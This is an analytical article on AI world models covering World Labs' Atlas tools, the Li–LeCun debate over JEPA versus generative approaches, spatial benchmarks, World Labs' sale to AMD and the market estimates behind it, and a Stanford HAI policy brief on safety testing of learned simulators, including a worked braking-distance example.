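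The November releases extended the rendering side. World Labs' *Frameboy* (5 November 2026) introduced a version of Atlas that streams up to 15 frames a second while the user steers the camera. Genie 3 reaches 24, but Atlas lets users set parts of the scene in advance with photographs. The real-time version runs on powerful graphics processors in the cloud, and the company admits that it is expensive compared with ordinary rendering on the user's own machine. In the same post, the company says it looks forward to models like Atlas serving as "powerful generative renderers", a surprising ambition given that its founder had called simulators the most consequential of the three.

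On 12 November, World Labs opened Atlas to the public with a set of tools. Viewfinder turns photographs into a scene that users can film from new angles. Other tools relight a splat scene or convert it into a mesh for a game engine. As with Marble, the conversion is a separate step. 爱范儿 tried the tools and reported that one frame costs 50 credits and a complete splat scene costs 5,000, which suggests that explicit 3D still takes a lot of work.

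The most interesting tool for Li's argument is Chisel, which builds a scene from a sketch or a description. When 爱范儿's reviewer uploaded a childish drawing of houses and a winding path, Chisel first generated a reference picture. A software agent then built a plain 3D model, adding doors and windows and repairing objects that floated or cut through one another, and Atlas generated the finished views over it. Chisel follows Li's order only in part, because the finished views depend on geometry, as Li recommends, but the geometry starts from a picture. According to the price list, the agent that builds the geometry runs on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from Google, rather than Atlas.

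## Li, LeCun and the claim that text is not enough

In June 2026, the Associated Press presented Li and Yann LeCun as two of the most prominent scientists trying to take AI beyond text. It summarized the idea behind their work by saying that a machine that can read a book also has to "read the room". LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris start-up. He and Li both complain that people use "world model" too loosely, but Li's claim is about space and LeCun's is about intelligence, so one of them could be right and the other wrong.

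### Two different claims

In the first section of her essay on the World Labs website, "The World Is Not Made of Words", Li credits language models with "an extraordinary command of concepts, vocabulary, and reasoning". But she writes that the physical world "runs on a different substrate", so machines also need models that learn how light falls on a surface or how an object responds to force. She sets no limit on what language models can achieve in their own field. A language model that handled spatial tasks as well as a model trained for them would be evidence against her claim.

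LeCun goes much further. In a 2025 interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he said that scaling up language models would never produce human-level AI. In April 2026 he told an audience that the industry's bet on this was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He explains why in a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), where he gives three reasons:

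1. A language model learns to predict its data in full detail. This works for text, where the next word comes from a finite list, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.
2. It has no world model, so it can't work out a plan by searching through the consequences of different actions.
3. Developers fill the gaps by training it on experts' answers, but users can always ask a question that no expert covered.

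LeCun's world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. This is the transition function of a partially observable Markov decision process, which Li assigns to simulators. A plain text-to-video model doesn't do this, and neither does a robot policy that only copies demonstrations. LeCun and Li want much the same function, but Li also wants people to be able to read the output.

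### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun often supports his view with a calculation, which he repeated in anneliesgamble's interview *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes a second). Developers train a large language model on a similar amount of text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

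The comparison doesn't prove much. Most of those bytes are repetition, because a wall looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind learn to speak and reason without any of that visual data. LeCun's former team at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the child's waking hours, and the model's abilities were still nothing like a four-year-old's.

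A better argument is that the child can act. LeCun points out to Manyika that at about eight months, babies in high chairs repeatedly throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. They couldn't do that kind of experiment by reading text or watching videos. This argument supports training on actions and their results, which developers could in principle do with a language model too.

### Two encoders and a predictor

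LeCun says he spent about ten years trying without success to make networks predict video pixel by pixel. His example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction.

Suppose the pen falls left (−1) or right (+1) equally often, and a network has to predict the result as a single number. If training penalises squared error, predicting either side gives an average penalty of 2, because the network is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Predicting 0 gives a penalty of only 1. The network therefore learns to predict that the pen will stay upright, which never happens.

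A diffusion model avoids this problem by sampling one of the two directions, so LeCun's objection applies less strongly to today's video generators. But the model still has to generate every detail of the fall. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), can leave out the direction and predict only that the pen will fall.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the video version that LeCun helped build at Meta. One training step goes like this:

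1. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks and removes some of them.
2. A first encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
3. A second encoder does the same with the complete clip. It is a slow-moving copy of the first, since its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights.
4. A predictor receives the first encoder's vectors and the positions of the missing blocks. It estimates the vectors that the second encoder produced for those blocks.
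5. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the estimates more accurate.

In symbols, the program reduces

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with gaps, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks where the gaps are. E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The error involves only vectors, so the network can ignore details it can't predict without increasing the error.

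This freedom creates a problem called collapse. If both encoders output zeros for every clip, the predictor can also output zeros and be right every time, even though the network has learned nothing. A language model can't collapse this way because the next word in its training text is fixed. V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse by never adjusting the second encoder directly, so no training step can directly change both encoders to make the prediction easier.

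In practice, JEPAs have been "notoriously fragile", as French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* puts it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun as a co-author, offer a simpler safeguard. They use a single encoder and train everything together with two terms. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which adapts their design to plan series of robot skills, writes the loss as

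‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the error in predicting the next observation, o′, from the present observation, o, and the action, a, which g converts into a form the predictor can use. The second term, R, penalises an encoder that gives every observation nearly the same vector, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. LeWorldModel has only about 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

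### A photograph as the goal

Assran and colleagues adapted V-JEPA 2 to control a robot by freezing its encoder and training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor estimates the vector of the next frame from earlier frames, the position of the robot's hand and the action. The user supplies a photograph of the finished task, which the encoder also turns into a vector. The planner then runs many series of movements through the predictor and looks for one whose predicted result is closest to that vector.

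The team tested this system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, using one ordinary camera and no training on the task. Meta announced success rates of 65 to 80 per cent.

These results show that a robot can plan with predictions that nobody can look at. However, the tasks were simple, and the robot needed extra photographs of intermediate steps. It also needs a picture of the goal, which is hard to get for a job that nobody has done yet. Assran and colleagues report that the system was sensitive to camera position, and they tried several positions before finding one that worked. The model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move. Explicit 3D coordinates would largely remove that problem, which supports Li's position.

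Another weakness of V-JEPA 2-AC is that it predicts a single outcome for each action. A robot that pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, for example, has to consider the small chance that the table is slippery. Wang and colleagues describe a variational JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes, but its developers have only analysed it in theory and tested it in toy experiments.

Research on the design has continued with LeWorldModel, which plans 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models. The speed matters because V-JEPA 2-AC was too slow for most robot work. More preprints from LeCun's circle followed in late May. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that they supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models were still brittle.

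AMI Labs has released little that outsiders can judge. Michael Rabbat, a senior author of V-JEPA 2, is its vice-president for world models. In September he said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI Labs lists industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses of its technology.

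### Blades of grass

Assran and colleagues use the exact position of each blade of grass in a field as an example of what a JEPA should ignore. People who use Atlas, World Labs' newest model, may want that kind of detail. When World Labs gave Atlas a photograph of a house with a pool, the model predicted a lawn nearby and drew it. A representation that recorded only that grass was probably there would not be enough for a film-maker, who needs an image of the lawn.

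The two designs also face different kinds of uncertainty. Atlas mostly moves a camera around a scene, and the input photographs already determine much of what the camera should see. It can invent the rest, such as the details of a lawn, as long as the result is plausible. A robot that lets go of a pen needs to predict what will happen next, and a plausible but wrong prediction can make its plan fail. LeCun's case against predicting pixels is therefore strongest for robots, while World Labs' products are mainly for people who want to see or measure a place.

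LeCun's criticism of generative models would still be a problem for Li if it held for robots in general, because she expects one model to render, simulate and plan. The evidence is mixed. NVIDIA's DreamZero, which generates video and robot commands together, produced better actions when its video predictions improved. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that modelling every detail ruins a system's ability to represent what matters. But V-JEPA 2-AC planned much faster than a comparable system that generated pixels.

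It is also hard to find out why a plan made with a JEPA failed. If Atlas puts a wall in the wrong place, an engineer can see the mistake in its depth map. If a JEPA makes the same mistake, the engineer sees a list of numbers and has to train a probe to find out what they represent. AMI Labs says it wants to work where reliability and safety matter, so it will need a good way to diagnose these failures.

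### Questions about a filmed room

Li has helped measure how well language models handle space. In December 2024 she, Saining Xie (who later co-founded AMI Labs) and other researchers introduced the VSI-Bench test in *Thinking in Space*. It has more than 5,000 questions about videos of real rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far the sofa is from the stove. People averaged 79 per cent, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 45 per cent. Telling the models to reason step by step in words did not help, but having them write out a map of the room first improved their answers about distance, which fits Li's argument.

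Those scores are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models several times. In November 2025, Xie's group published *Cambrian-S*, with Li and LeCun among its authors. The group took a model built on a language model, trained it on a large new set of spatial questions, and raised its VSI-Bench score by about 30 points. So a language model can learn a good deal about space from the right data. The model still did badly on very long videos, where it had to remember where things had appeared or keep counting objects from room to room. *Cambrian-S* concluded that scale alone would not fix this. It proposed a network that predicts the vector of the next frame, much as a JEPA does, and uses its prediction errors to decide what to remember.

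In 2026, for example, Bai and Xiong tried to use Qwen3.5, a large model that handles images and text, to turn pictures of simple robot tasks into lists of objects and positions. It could identify what was in the scene but could not give reliable coordinates, so they used conventional image-processing software instead. Yet the agent that builds 3D models in World Labs' own Chisel tool runs on a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon. Current models may be better at writing down geometry than at extracting it from a picture.

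At Brown, LeCun called language-based systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He was exaggerating. In the *RoboColosseum* trials on real robots that autumn, general AI models got further with tasks more often than policies built specially for robots did, though every system failed at most of the tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the consequences of actions

LeCun told anneliesgamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to checking this claim. It puts a program into small games made of coloured squares, with no instructions. The program has to work out what each move does and how to win by trying things, and it loses points if it needs many more moves than people do. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the leading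 models scored under 1 per cent.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize verified the 100 per cent score.

Even the lower score is strong evidence against "completely incapable", because a program can hardly learn an unfamiliar game efficiently without anticipating what its moves will do. The 30-point gap shows that the software around the model also mattered a lot. LeCun could argue that this software supplies part of what he thinks a language model lacks.

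The test doesn't address his argument about noisy physical data, because each coloured square has a definite position and each move has one clear result. No game requires a program to judge how hard to grip a cup. The test also provides little evidence about Li's claim, since flat grids don't involve depth, hidden surfaces or changes of viewpoint.

### What the 2026 proofs bear on

AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in the second half of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified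 the proof the next day.

LeCun had already told anneliesgamble that language models do well at mathematics and coding because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Proving a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't teach a robot to carry a full cup of coffee. The proofs therefore don't refute his claim about everyday common sense, and they fit Li's view of language models as strong reasoners.

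The proofs weaken two of LeCun's reasons, however. He told Manyika that a language model seems smart until it is asked a question outside its training, and then produces nonsense. Nobody could have trained Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. He also said that language models don't search for answers, but thousands of agents are searching when they try out ideas and use a computer to check the results.

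LeCun has a reply to the second point. In the same conversation, he said that a system that produces many candidates and picks the best is no longer a "pure" language model. That may save his claim but makes it much less important. If only a bare next-word predictor is a dead end, the companies he criticises can agree with him and carry on, because they already add search, tools and further training.

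He also expected AI to remain a tool for a long time, with scientists supervising it as they do doctoral students. In mathematics, at least, AI is progressing faster than LeCun expected. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Is a model of the world necessary?

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz thinks Li and LeCun are both looking for something that may not be needed. In a reply to Li's essay, he praised her classification but argued that video generators already produce objects that fall and collide, without any physics engine or inner scene, just by continuing a sequence. Physics shows up in what they generate because it shaped the footage they learned from. He suggests that if some steps in the sequence were actions, the same process would begin to look like an agent moving through a world.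 He made a longer case in February in *The End of the World (Models)*.

Barenholtz is right that good behaviour doesn't prove that a network contains a simulator. But he also says that generators contain nothing like an inner scene, and Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found evidence against this in Stable Diffusion. The model had only learned to remove noise from pictures, yet the layout of its images depended on a rough internal record of depth.

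To continue a video well, a model also has to keep track of hidden objects. Suppose a magician puts a coin under the left of two identical cups, and nothing moves for a minute. To show the right result when someone lifts the left cup, the model has to use the fact that the coin is there. It might store this fact or recover it from earlier frames when needed. Barenholtz could call the second method mere continuation, but the model would still be using information about an object nobody can see, which is most of what Li means by state.

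His account does describe one common failure well. Video models trained on colliding balls did well at familiar speeds and badly at unfamiliar ones, as you would expect if they had learned patterns in the footage but not the physical laws behind them. This is a reason to want something closer to a model of the world, at least for a robot that will meet unfamiliar objects.

### Knowledge and motor control

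In *Nobody gets this right*, David Shapiro (daveshap) objects to the slogan that the world is not made of words. He thinks critics who say language models lack world models usually mean that the models can't control a body. Bats, mice and cats can do that, he argues, but nobody expects them to cure cancer. He would define a useful world model as a grasp of physics, chemistry and mathematics, which he says language models already have. He also points out that developers have trained these models on images, audio and video for years.

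This is a fair criticism of the slogan. A model can have a great deal of knowledge about cups without being able to pick one up, so a robot's clumsiness is poor evidence that its model lacks knowledge. "Language model" is also now a misleading name for systems that take in pictures and sound.

But spatial ability is more than motor control. Answering a VSI-Bench question about the distance from a sofa to a stove requires no motor skill, yet the models of 2024 did badly at it. Shapiro also expects vision-language-action models to make robots' physical skills "a solved problem" before long. The low success rates of such models in *RoboColosseum* suggest that this is optimistic.

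His claim that world models add nothing to medicine depends on a narrow meaning of the term. It is a stronger objection to Li, whose subject is space, than to LeCun. By LeCun's definition, a program that predicts how a treatment will change a patient's blood sugar is a world model, even though it involves no geometry. Such a program would be useful to doctors choosing between treatments.

### A language model that asks for a film clip

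Two research projects combine ideas from both sides. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Einstein World Models*, keep the language model in charge but let it call a video generator when it needs to picture something. The name refers to Einstein's thought experiment about chasing a beam of light. The process has four steps:

1. The language model reasons about a problem in text.
2. If seeing the scene might help, it writes a request to the video generator.
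3. The generator returns a short clip, which becomes part of the reasoning.
4. The language model treats the clip as a hypothesis. It can ask for another clip with changed conditions, or give its answer.

In training, the model would get 1 point for a correct answer, and developers could subtract λM/B, where M is the number of clips it requests, B is a budget and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.2 and B = 4, each clip lowers the score by 0.05, so requesting one raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

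Nwadike and colleagues adapt Li's three classes but change their importance. In their version, renderers are the default. Simulators are optional, since the language model can get a similar effect by having a renderer generate several clips. The language model still does the planning.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. One of its examples shows a likely difficulty. A juggler throws a blue ball one metre up and a purple ball two metres up, then carefully climbs a tall ladder with a balloon on her head. The question is where the purple ball is now, compared with the blue one. Both have landed long before she reaches the top, so they are at the same height. A generated clip would probably follow the juggler up the ladder while the balls fell out of view, and video models are poor at keeping track of changes off camera. The clip could easily mislead a model that would have answered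 correctly by reasoning in words.

### A world model written as a program

Bai and Xiong's *VisualPatchWorld* represents the world as a short program, which an engineer can read and correct. It first chooses the right kind of rule by running small experiments, such as pushing a block and checking whether it keeps sliding. It then adjusts the numbers in that rule until the program's predictions match recorded movements over several steps. A planner uses the program to compare possible actions.

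Bai and Xiong tested it on four simulated tasks that Maes and colleagues had used for LeWorldModel: moving between two rooms, reaching with an arm, pushing a block and moving a cube. POMDP-Coder, the best earlier code-based method in their comparison, has a language model write the program. The last two columns show a version in which a conventional physics engine rechecks the most promising plans, about 30 per cent of the total, and the physics engine alone.

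| Task | LeWorldModel (JEPA) | POMDP-Coder | VisualPatchWorld | With engine check | Physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Reaching | 86% | 18% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing | 96% | 0% | 22% | 96% | 96% |
| Cube | 74% | 66% | 86% | 84% | 94% |
| Average | 85.8% | 45.5% | 69.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

POMDP-Coder's language model could write any program that fitted the recordings, and it often used the wrong kind of rule. *VisualPatchWorld* did better partly because its developers gave it a short list of suitable rules for each task. This also limits it, since someone has to write a new list for each new kind of task.

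The comparison with LeWorldModel is less direct because LeWorldModel learned from images, while the simulator gave the two code-based methods exact positions for both learning and planning. When *VisualPatchWorld* had to work out the positions from images while planning, its average fell to 61 per cent. Even with exact positions, it succeeded at only 22 per cent of the pushing tasks, compared with 96 per cent for a JEPA whose predictions people can't read. A small error about the moment of contact made it reject good plans. A description that people can inspect therefore isn't necessarily one a robot can use, and the readable program matched the JEPA at pushing a block only with help from a hand-written physics engine.

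## The trillion-dollar market and the money behind world models

Li argues for simulators on commercial as well as technical grounds, calling the commercial surface area of simulation "enormous" in her essay on the World Labs website. The only figure she gives is NVIDIA's trillion-dollar estimate for Omniverse, which is the source of the sum in TMTPost's headline. NVIDIA hopes to make those sales itself. It was also an investor in World Labs, according to TMTPost's October article.

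### What the estimate counts

Li gives no date for the trillion-dollar figure and doesn't say whether it is annual. The markets she lists under it also overlap. Digital twins often model factories or warehouses, so adding the markets together could count some customers twice.

NVIDIA made a broader trillion-dollar estimate in March 2022, when it told investors that this was the long-term opportunity for the whole company. Omniverse software made up $150 billion of it, and the rest was gaming, other AI software, cars, and chips and systems. NVIDIA may well have raised its Omniverse estimate since then, but it matters whether the newer figure covers only simulation software or also the chips that run it.

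Sales have been far smaller. NVIDIA's accounts for the year to January 2025 do not list Omniverse separately but include it in professional visualization, along with graphics cards for workstations. The whole group brought in about $1.9 billion, or 0.2 per cent of $1 trillion. That figure leaves out the data-centre chips customers buy to run Omniverse, which NVIDIA counts elsewhere.

### From an addressable market to revenue

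To see how the two numbers can differ so much, suppose that a company sells simulation software and that 200,000 factories and warehouses are large enough to use it.

1. The company assumes that each site could spend $50,000 a year. Its addressable market is 200,000 × $50,000, or $10 billion a year.
2. Only one site in five wants a simulation, which leaves 40,000.
3. Rivals win three-quarters of those, which leaves 10,000 customers.
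4. After discounts, each customer pays $20,000. The company's revenue is $200 million, or 2 per cent of its addressable market.

The price in the first step is the easiest assumption to change. If the company decides its software saves each site $500,000 a year and that it could charge that much, the addressable market grows to $100 billion with no new customers. A market of a trillion dollars a year would require a million sites to spend $1 million each.

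Even a reliable estimate would be weak evidence about demand for learned simulators, because Omniverse relies mainly on hand-written physics engines and on scenes that people have built. A carmaker that pays for a digital twin of its factory is buying a simulator in Li's sense, but nothing in it has to be learned from data. The figure is therefore more relevant to her claim that simulation matters commercially than to what a company like World Labs could earn. World Labs would have to replace part of the existing software or find customers who can't afford to build scenes by hand. There could be many such customers if generated scenes do cut weeks of modelling to hours.

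### What investors and AMD paid

World Labs' *Research & Insights* page dates the company's last funding announcement to 18 February 2026. TMTPost's October article reports that the round raised $1 billion and valued the company at about $5.4 billion, including the new money. That article is AI-generated, so its figures need support from other sources. Oreskovic's Fortune article, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026), gives some support for the size of the round. It reports that World Labs had raised roughly $1 billion in all, while TMTPost gives a total of about $1.2 billion.

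On 28 September, World Labs (2026) announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to join AMD. Oreskovic gives the price as $8.2 billion, paid entirely in AMD shares. AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li became an executive vice president and chief scientist, and she reports to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Her co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with her.

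If the February valuation is right, AMD paid about 52 per cent more for World Labs than investors had valued it at seven months earlier. The $1 billion invested in February would have bought about 18.5 per cent of the company. At the sale price, that stake would be worth roughly $1.5 billion in AMD stock, ignoring any shares World Labs issued in between.

AMD knew World Labs well. AMD says in *Investing in World Labs* that its investment arm took part in World Labs' Series B and again in its latest funding round. Li described Su as a great friend and an early investor. Engineers from the two companies had worked together since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD processors. A buyer in that position can judge the researchers and the technology better than most outsiders, which makes the price more informative. But AMD had already invested twice, so its offer was hardly an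 independent assessment.

### Revenue and paying users

World Labs had never published a revenue figure, according to TMTPost's October article. The company began selling Marble in November 2025, and in January 2026 it opened a service that lets other companies' software use Marble to generate worlds. TMTPost describes Marble's users as mainly teams in games, film and virtual reality, so much of the early demand seems to have come from people who wanted scenes to look at or edit. Less seems to have come from the engineers and robot developers who most need accurate physics.

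TMTPost reports that Decart, an Israeli company that makes interactive video models, claims more than 100,000 developers, most of them working on online shopping and live streaming. That number doesn't show how many of them pay. In June, the Associated Press wrote that the near-term uses of world models were less obvious than those of AI coding tools.

A software company priced at ten times its yearly revenue would need $820 million in revenue to sell for $8.2 billion. World Labs is very unlikely to have had that much, since its first commercial product was ten months old. AMD must have paid mostly for the researchers and what they might build. Outsiders may never learn how well Marble sold, because AMD can now combine its revenue with that of a much larger business.

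### A label for raising money

In March 2026, Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive of LeCun's company AMI Labs, predicted to TechCrunch that "world model" would be the next buzzword and that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. TMTPost, which recounted the prediction in an October article, similarly complained that investors often value a renderer by what they hope a planner will one day do.

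LeBrun had an interest in saying this. AMI Labs launched that same month and calls itself a world-model laboratory, so it stood to gain from casting doubt on imitators. Many AI companies had not adopted the name by September, so his prediction was wrong if taken literally, but the label did spread. In July, Fang Han, chairman of Kunlun Tech, which makes the Matrix-Game models, declared 2026 "year one" of world models.

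Li's classification is useful to investors because it prompts them to ask what a company's model outputs. But her definitions are broad enough that a company whose software makes video clips, or whose robots copy demonstrations, can still truthfully say it builds world models.

Funding totals are also loosely defined. TMTPost reports that "physical AI" companies worldwide raised more than $6.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That category covers robotics as well as world models, so the total can't show how much went into simulators or whether investors share Li's ranking.

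### Li's stake in the ranking

When Li published the essay, she ran a company that was moving into the category she ranked highest, so she stood to gain if customers and investors agreed with her. She didn't conceal this, but it is still a conflict of interest.

Suppose a reader thinks Li's claim is as likely to be true as false. The founder of a company that is entering simulation would probably rank simulators first either way, with a probability of, say, 95 per cent if the claim is true and 90 per cent if it is false. Her ranking should then raise the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51 per cent. Her endorsement is almost no evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make the claim less likely. She may also have chosen the business because she already believed the argument.

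Some of Li's reasoning is easier to check than the rest. Readers can see for themselves that a renderer trained only on camera movements can't distinguish a steel cup from a stoneware one, but most have to take her word for her sweeping statement about robot demonstrations. Her financial interest could also have influenced which facts she chose. Simulation is the only one of the three functions for which she gives a separate market estimate.

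Some of Li's statements deserve more weight because they went against her interest. She wrote that the field's hardest open problems are in simulation, and she classed her own company's RTFM as a renderer. In a later interview she accepted a comparison between world models and the chatbots of 2019, which could discourage investors.

Li's financial interest has changed since June. AMD sells processors that can run renderers, simulators and planners, so she now has less reason to favour simulators and more reason to favour any model that needs a lot of computing. As a founder, she presumably received AMD shares.

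### What AMD was buying

Li explained the sale in a public letter called *To Seek a Newer World*, a phrase from Tennyson's "Ulysses". According to TMTPost, she promised a research organisation inside AMD that will last for decades, along with widely available open models. Li also wrote on X that without a focused hardware effort, AI "remains trapped in the digital world". In that post, which Oreskovic quotes at length, she argues about access to hardware and does not say that simulators are the most important kind of world model.

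AMD's reasons were similar. It wanted to develop hardware, software and systems around the needs of emerging models, according to Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026). The World Labs researchers will keep developing their own models while working with AMD's engineers, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). The acquisition could pay off whether or not Li is right about simulators. If the researchers' advice helped AMD earn an extra $800 million a year from its chips, the company would recover the $8.2 billion price in about ten years.

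TMTPost's October article argues that advice was probably not the main attraction, since AMD was already getting it through the partnership. It suggests that AMD wanted the team to itself, partly because NVIDIA had also invested, and needed something to compete with NVIDIA's Cosmos models. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about AMD's motives. It would also give AMD a reason to buy any good world-model team, whichever function the team ranks first.

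The purchase is better evidence that AMD expects world models to use a lot of computing power than that it expects Li's unified model to prevail. Separate families of renderers, simulators and planners would also use a lot of computing power, so AMD could think the team worth buying without predicting which approach will succeed.

The owners' decision to sell World Labs to AMD counts slightly against the most optimistic reading of the trillion-dollar figure. One per cent of a market worth a trillion dollars a year would be $10 billion in annual revenue, more than AMD paid for the whole company. Owners who expected to reach that soon would be unlikely to have sold at this price. But they took payment in shares, so they still gain if AMD profits from world models, and training large models was going to cost far more than World Labs had earned. Li never predicted that World Labs would win any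 particular share of the market.

AMD's share price barely moved after the announcement. TMTPost took this as a sign that investors can't yet put a value on world models. A simpler explanation is that the deal was small for AMD, which paid about $50 billion for the chipmaker Xilinx in 2022.

AMD's chip designs will show more about its expectations than the purchase does. TMTPost estimates that a new chip takes three to five years to go from definition to mass production. Developers, meanwhile, replace their world models every few months. A general-purpose processor can run whatever models come next. If AMD instead builds chips around the requirements of models like Atlas, it will be betting that those requirements will be much the same around 2030.

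## What follows for safety testing and regulation

On 27 July 2026, Stanford HAI published a policy brief by Zhang, Li and seven colleagues that uses Li's division of world models into renderers, simulators and planners to explain the technology to governments. They argue that AI policy has so far concentrated on what chatbots and image generators produce, and on which actions agents may take and who supervises them. World models raise the further question of whether a learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use.

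A generated environment that is good enough for one purpose can be dangerous for another. A street where cars grip the road too well would do no harm in a film. But if a company uses the same street to develop a self-driving car, the error carries over to every car trained there and to any safety certificate that relies on it.

### A car that passes its own test

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that learns to drive in a simulation that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The car learns to drive too fast on wet roads but still scores well because its developers test it in the same simulation. Amy Zegart, a co-author, gave the same example in the August interview with Stanford HAI.

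Neither version includes numbers, but the formula for how far a sliding cup travels, v²/(2μg), also works for a braking car. Suppose the friction coefficient μ on a wet road is 0.7 in the simulation and 0.4 in reality. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs these distances to stop:

| Speed | In the simulation (0.7) | On the real road (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 16.4 m | 28.7 m |
| 72 km/h | 29.2 m | 51.0 m |
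| 90 km/h | 45.6 m | 79.7 m |

Suppose the car comes round a bend and sees a stopped lorry 35 metres ahead. In training, it gains points for a quick trip and loses many more for a crash, so it learns to take the bend at 72 km/h, the fastest of the three speeds that avoids a crash in the simulation. At that speed, it stops almost six metres short of the lorry in the simulation but hits it at about 40 km/h on the real road.

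The test can't reveal the fault because the simulation calculates every stop with 0.7 and never uses the real value, 0.4. Running the test a million times would only make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. The test also gives the dangerous car a higher score than a car that took the bend at 54 km/h, the only safe speed of the three, because the safe car would finish its trips later.

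A single braking test on a wet track would expose the error. If a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) needs 51 metres to stop, the friction coefficient is μ = 20²/(2 × 9.8 × 51), or about 0.4. If the simulator is learned and has no friction value to look up, evaluators could have it generate the same stop and compare the distances. Knowing what to check is harder, because the simulation might be right about friction but wrong about how well spray hides a cyclist. A second simulator would help only if it had different faults, and simulators from two companies that both trained on footage from dry cities might get rain wrong in the same way.

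The day after the brief came out, Li's own company, World Labs, presented its simulation-based robotics method as a way both to train and to evaluate policies. In its cube-passing experiment, World Labs also ran the policies on real robots, an outside check that is missing in the car example.

### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

Zhang and colleagues claim that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. VBench measures how good a video looks and how well it follows the prompt. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test whether generated events obey everyday physics. WorldArena also evaluates how useful a model is for training and testing robots, and LIBERO measures how well robots complete simulated tasks. In the August interview, Li said that leading models now get near-perfect scores on simulated tasks but are still not very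 reliable in the real world.

The claim seems right, and a simple calculation suggests that it will stay right for some time. A model that fails in one scene out of 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of passing a benchmark of 300 scenes without an error (0.9999³⁰⁰). A large fleet of taxis could meet 10,000 wet bends in a few days, so a failure that the benchmark would almost certainly miss could soon cause a crash. Benchmarks also average over many kinds of scene, while an official approving a car for rain needs to know how wrong its braking distances could be. A benchmark can still be a good reason to reject a model, because a model that fails 30 of 300 scenes clearly isn't ready.

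### Measurement, purchasing and shared data

Zhang and colleagues think rigid rules would be premature. They want the US government to first fund better ways to measure world models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop shared evaluation methods, and the agencies responsible for each sector would define the relevant operating conditions and what companies must report. Until those methods are ready, existing safety regimes should keep requiring rigorous field tests. Li supported this in the interview, even though her company was selling simulation at the time. She said that "we can't shortcut real-world validation just because a system looks good in simulation".

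The second set of proposals concerns public purchasing. An agency that buys a self-driving shuttle needs to know how it handles rare and dangerous events, and often only simulation can test these on a large scale. The most useful simulator is usually the vendor's own, because it includes confidential details of the shuttle's sensors and known failures. The agency may then be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only under conditions the vendor chose. Zhang and colleagues want agencies to be able to examine the vendor's simulator and combine its results with real-world tests. They also want someone other than the developer to define the test conditions and run the evaluation.

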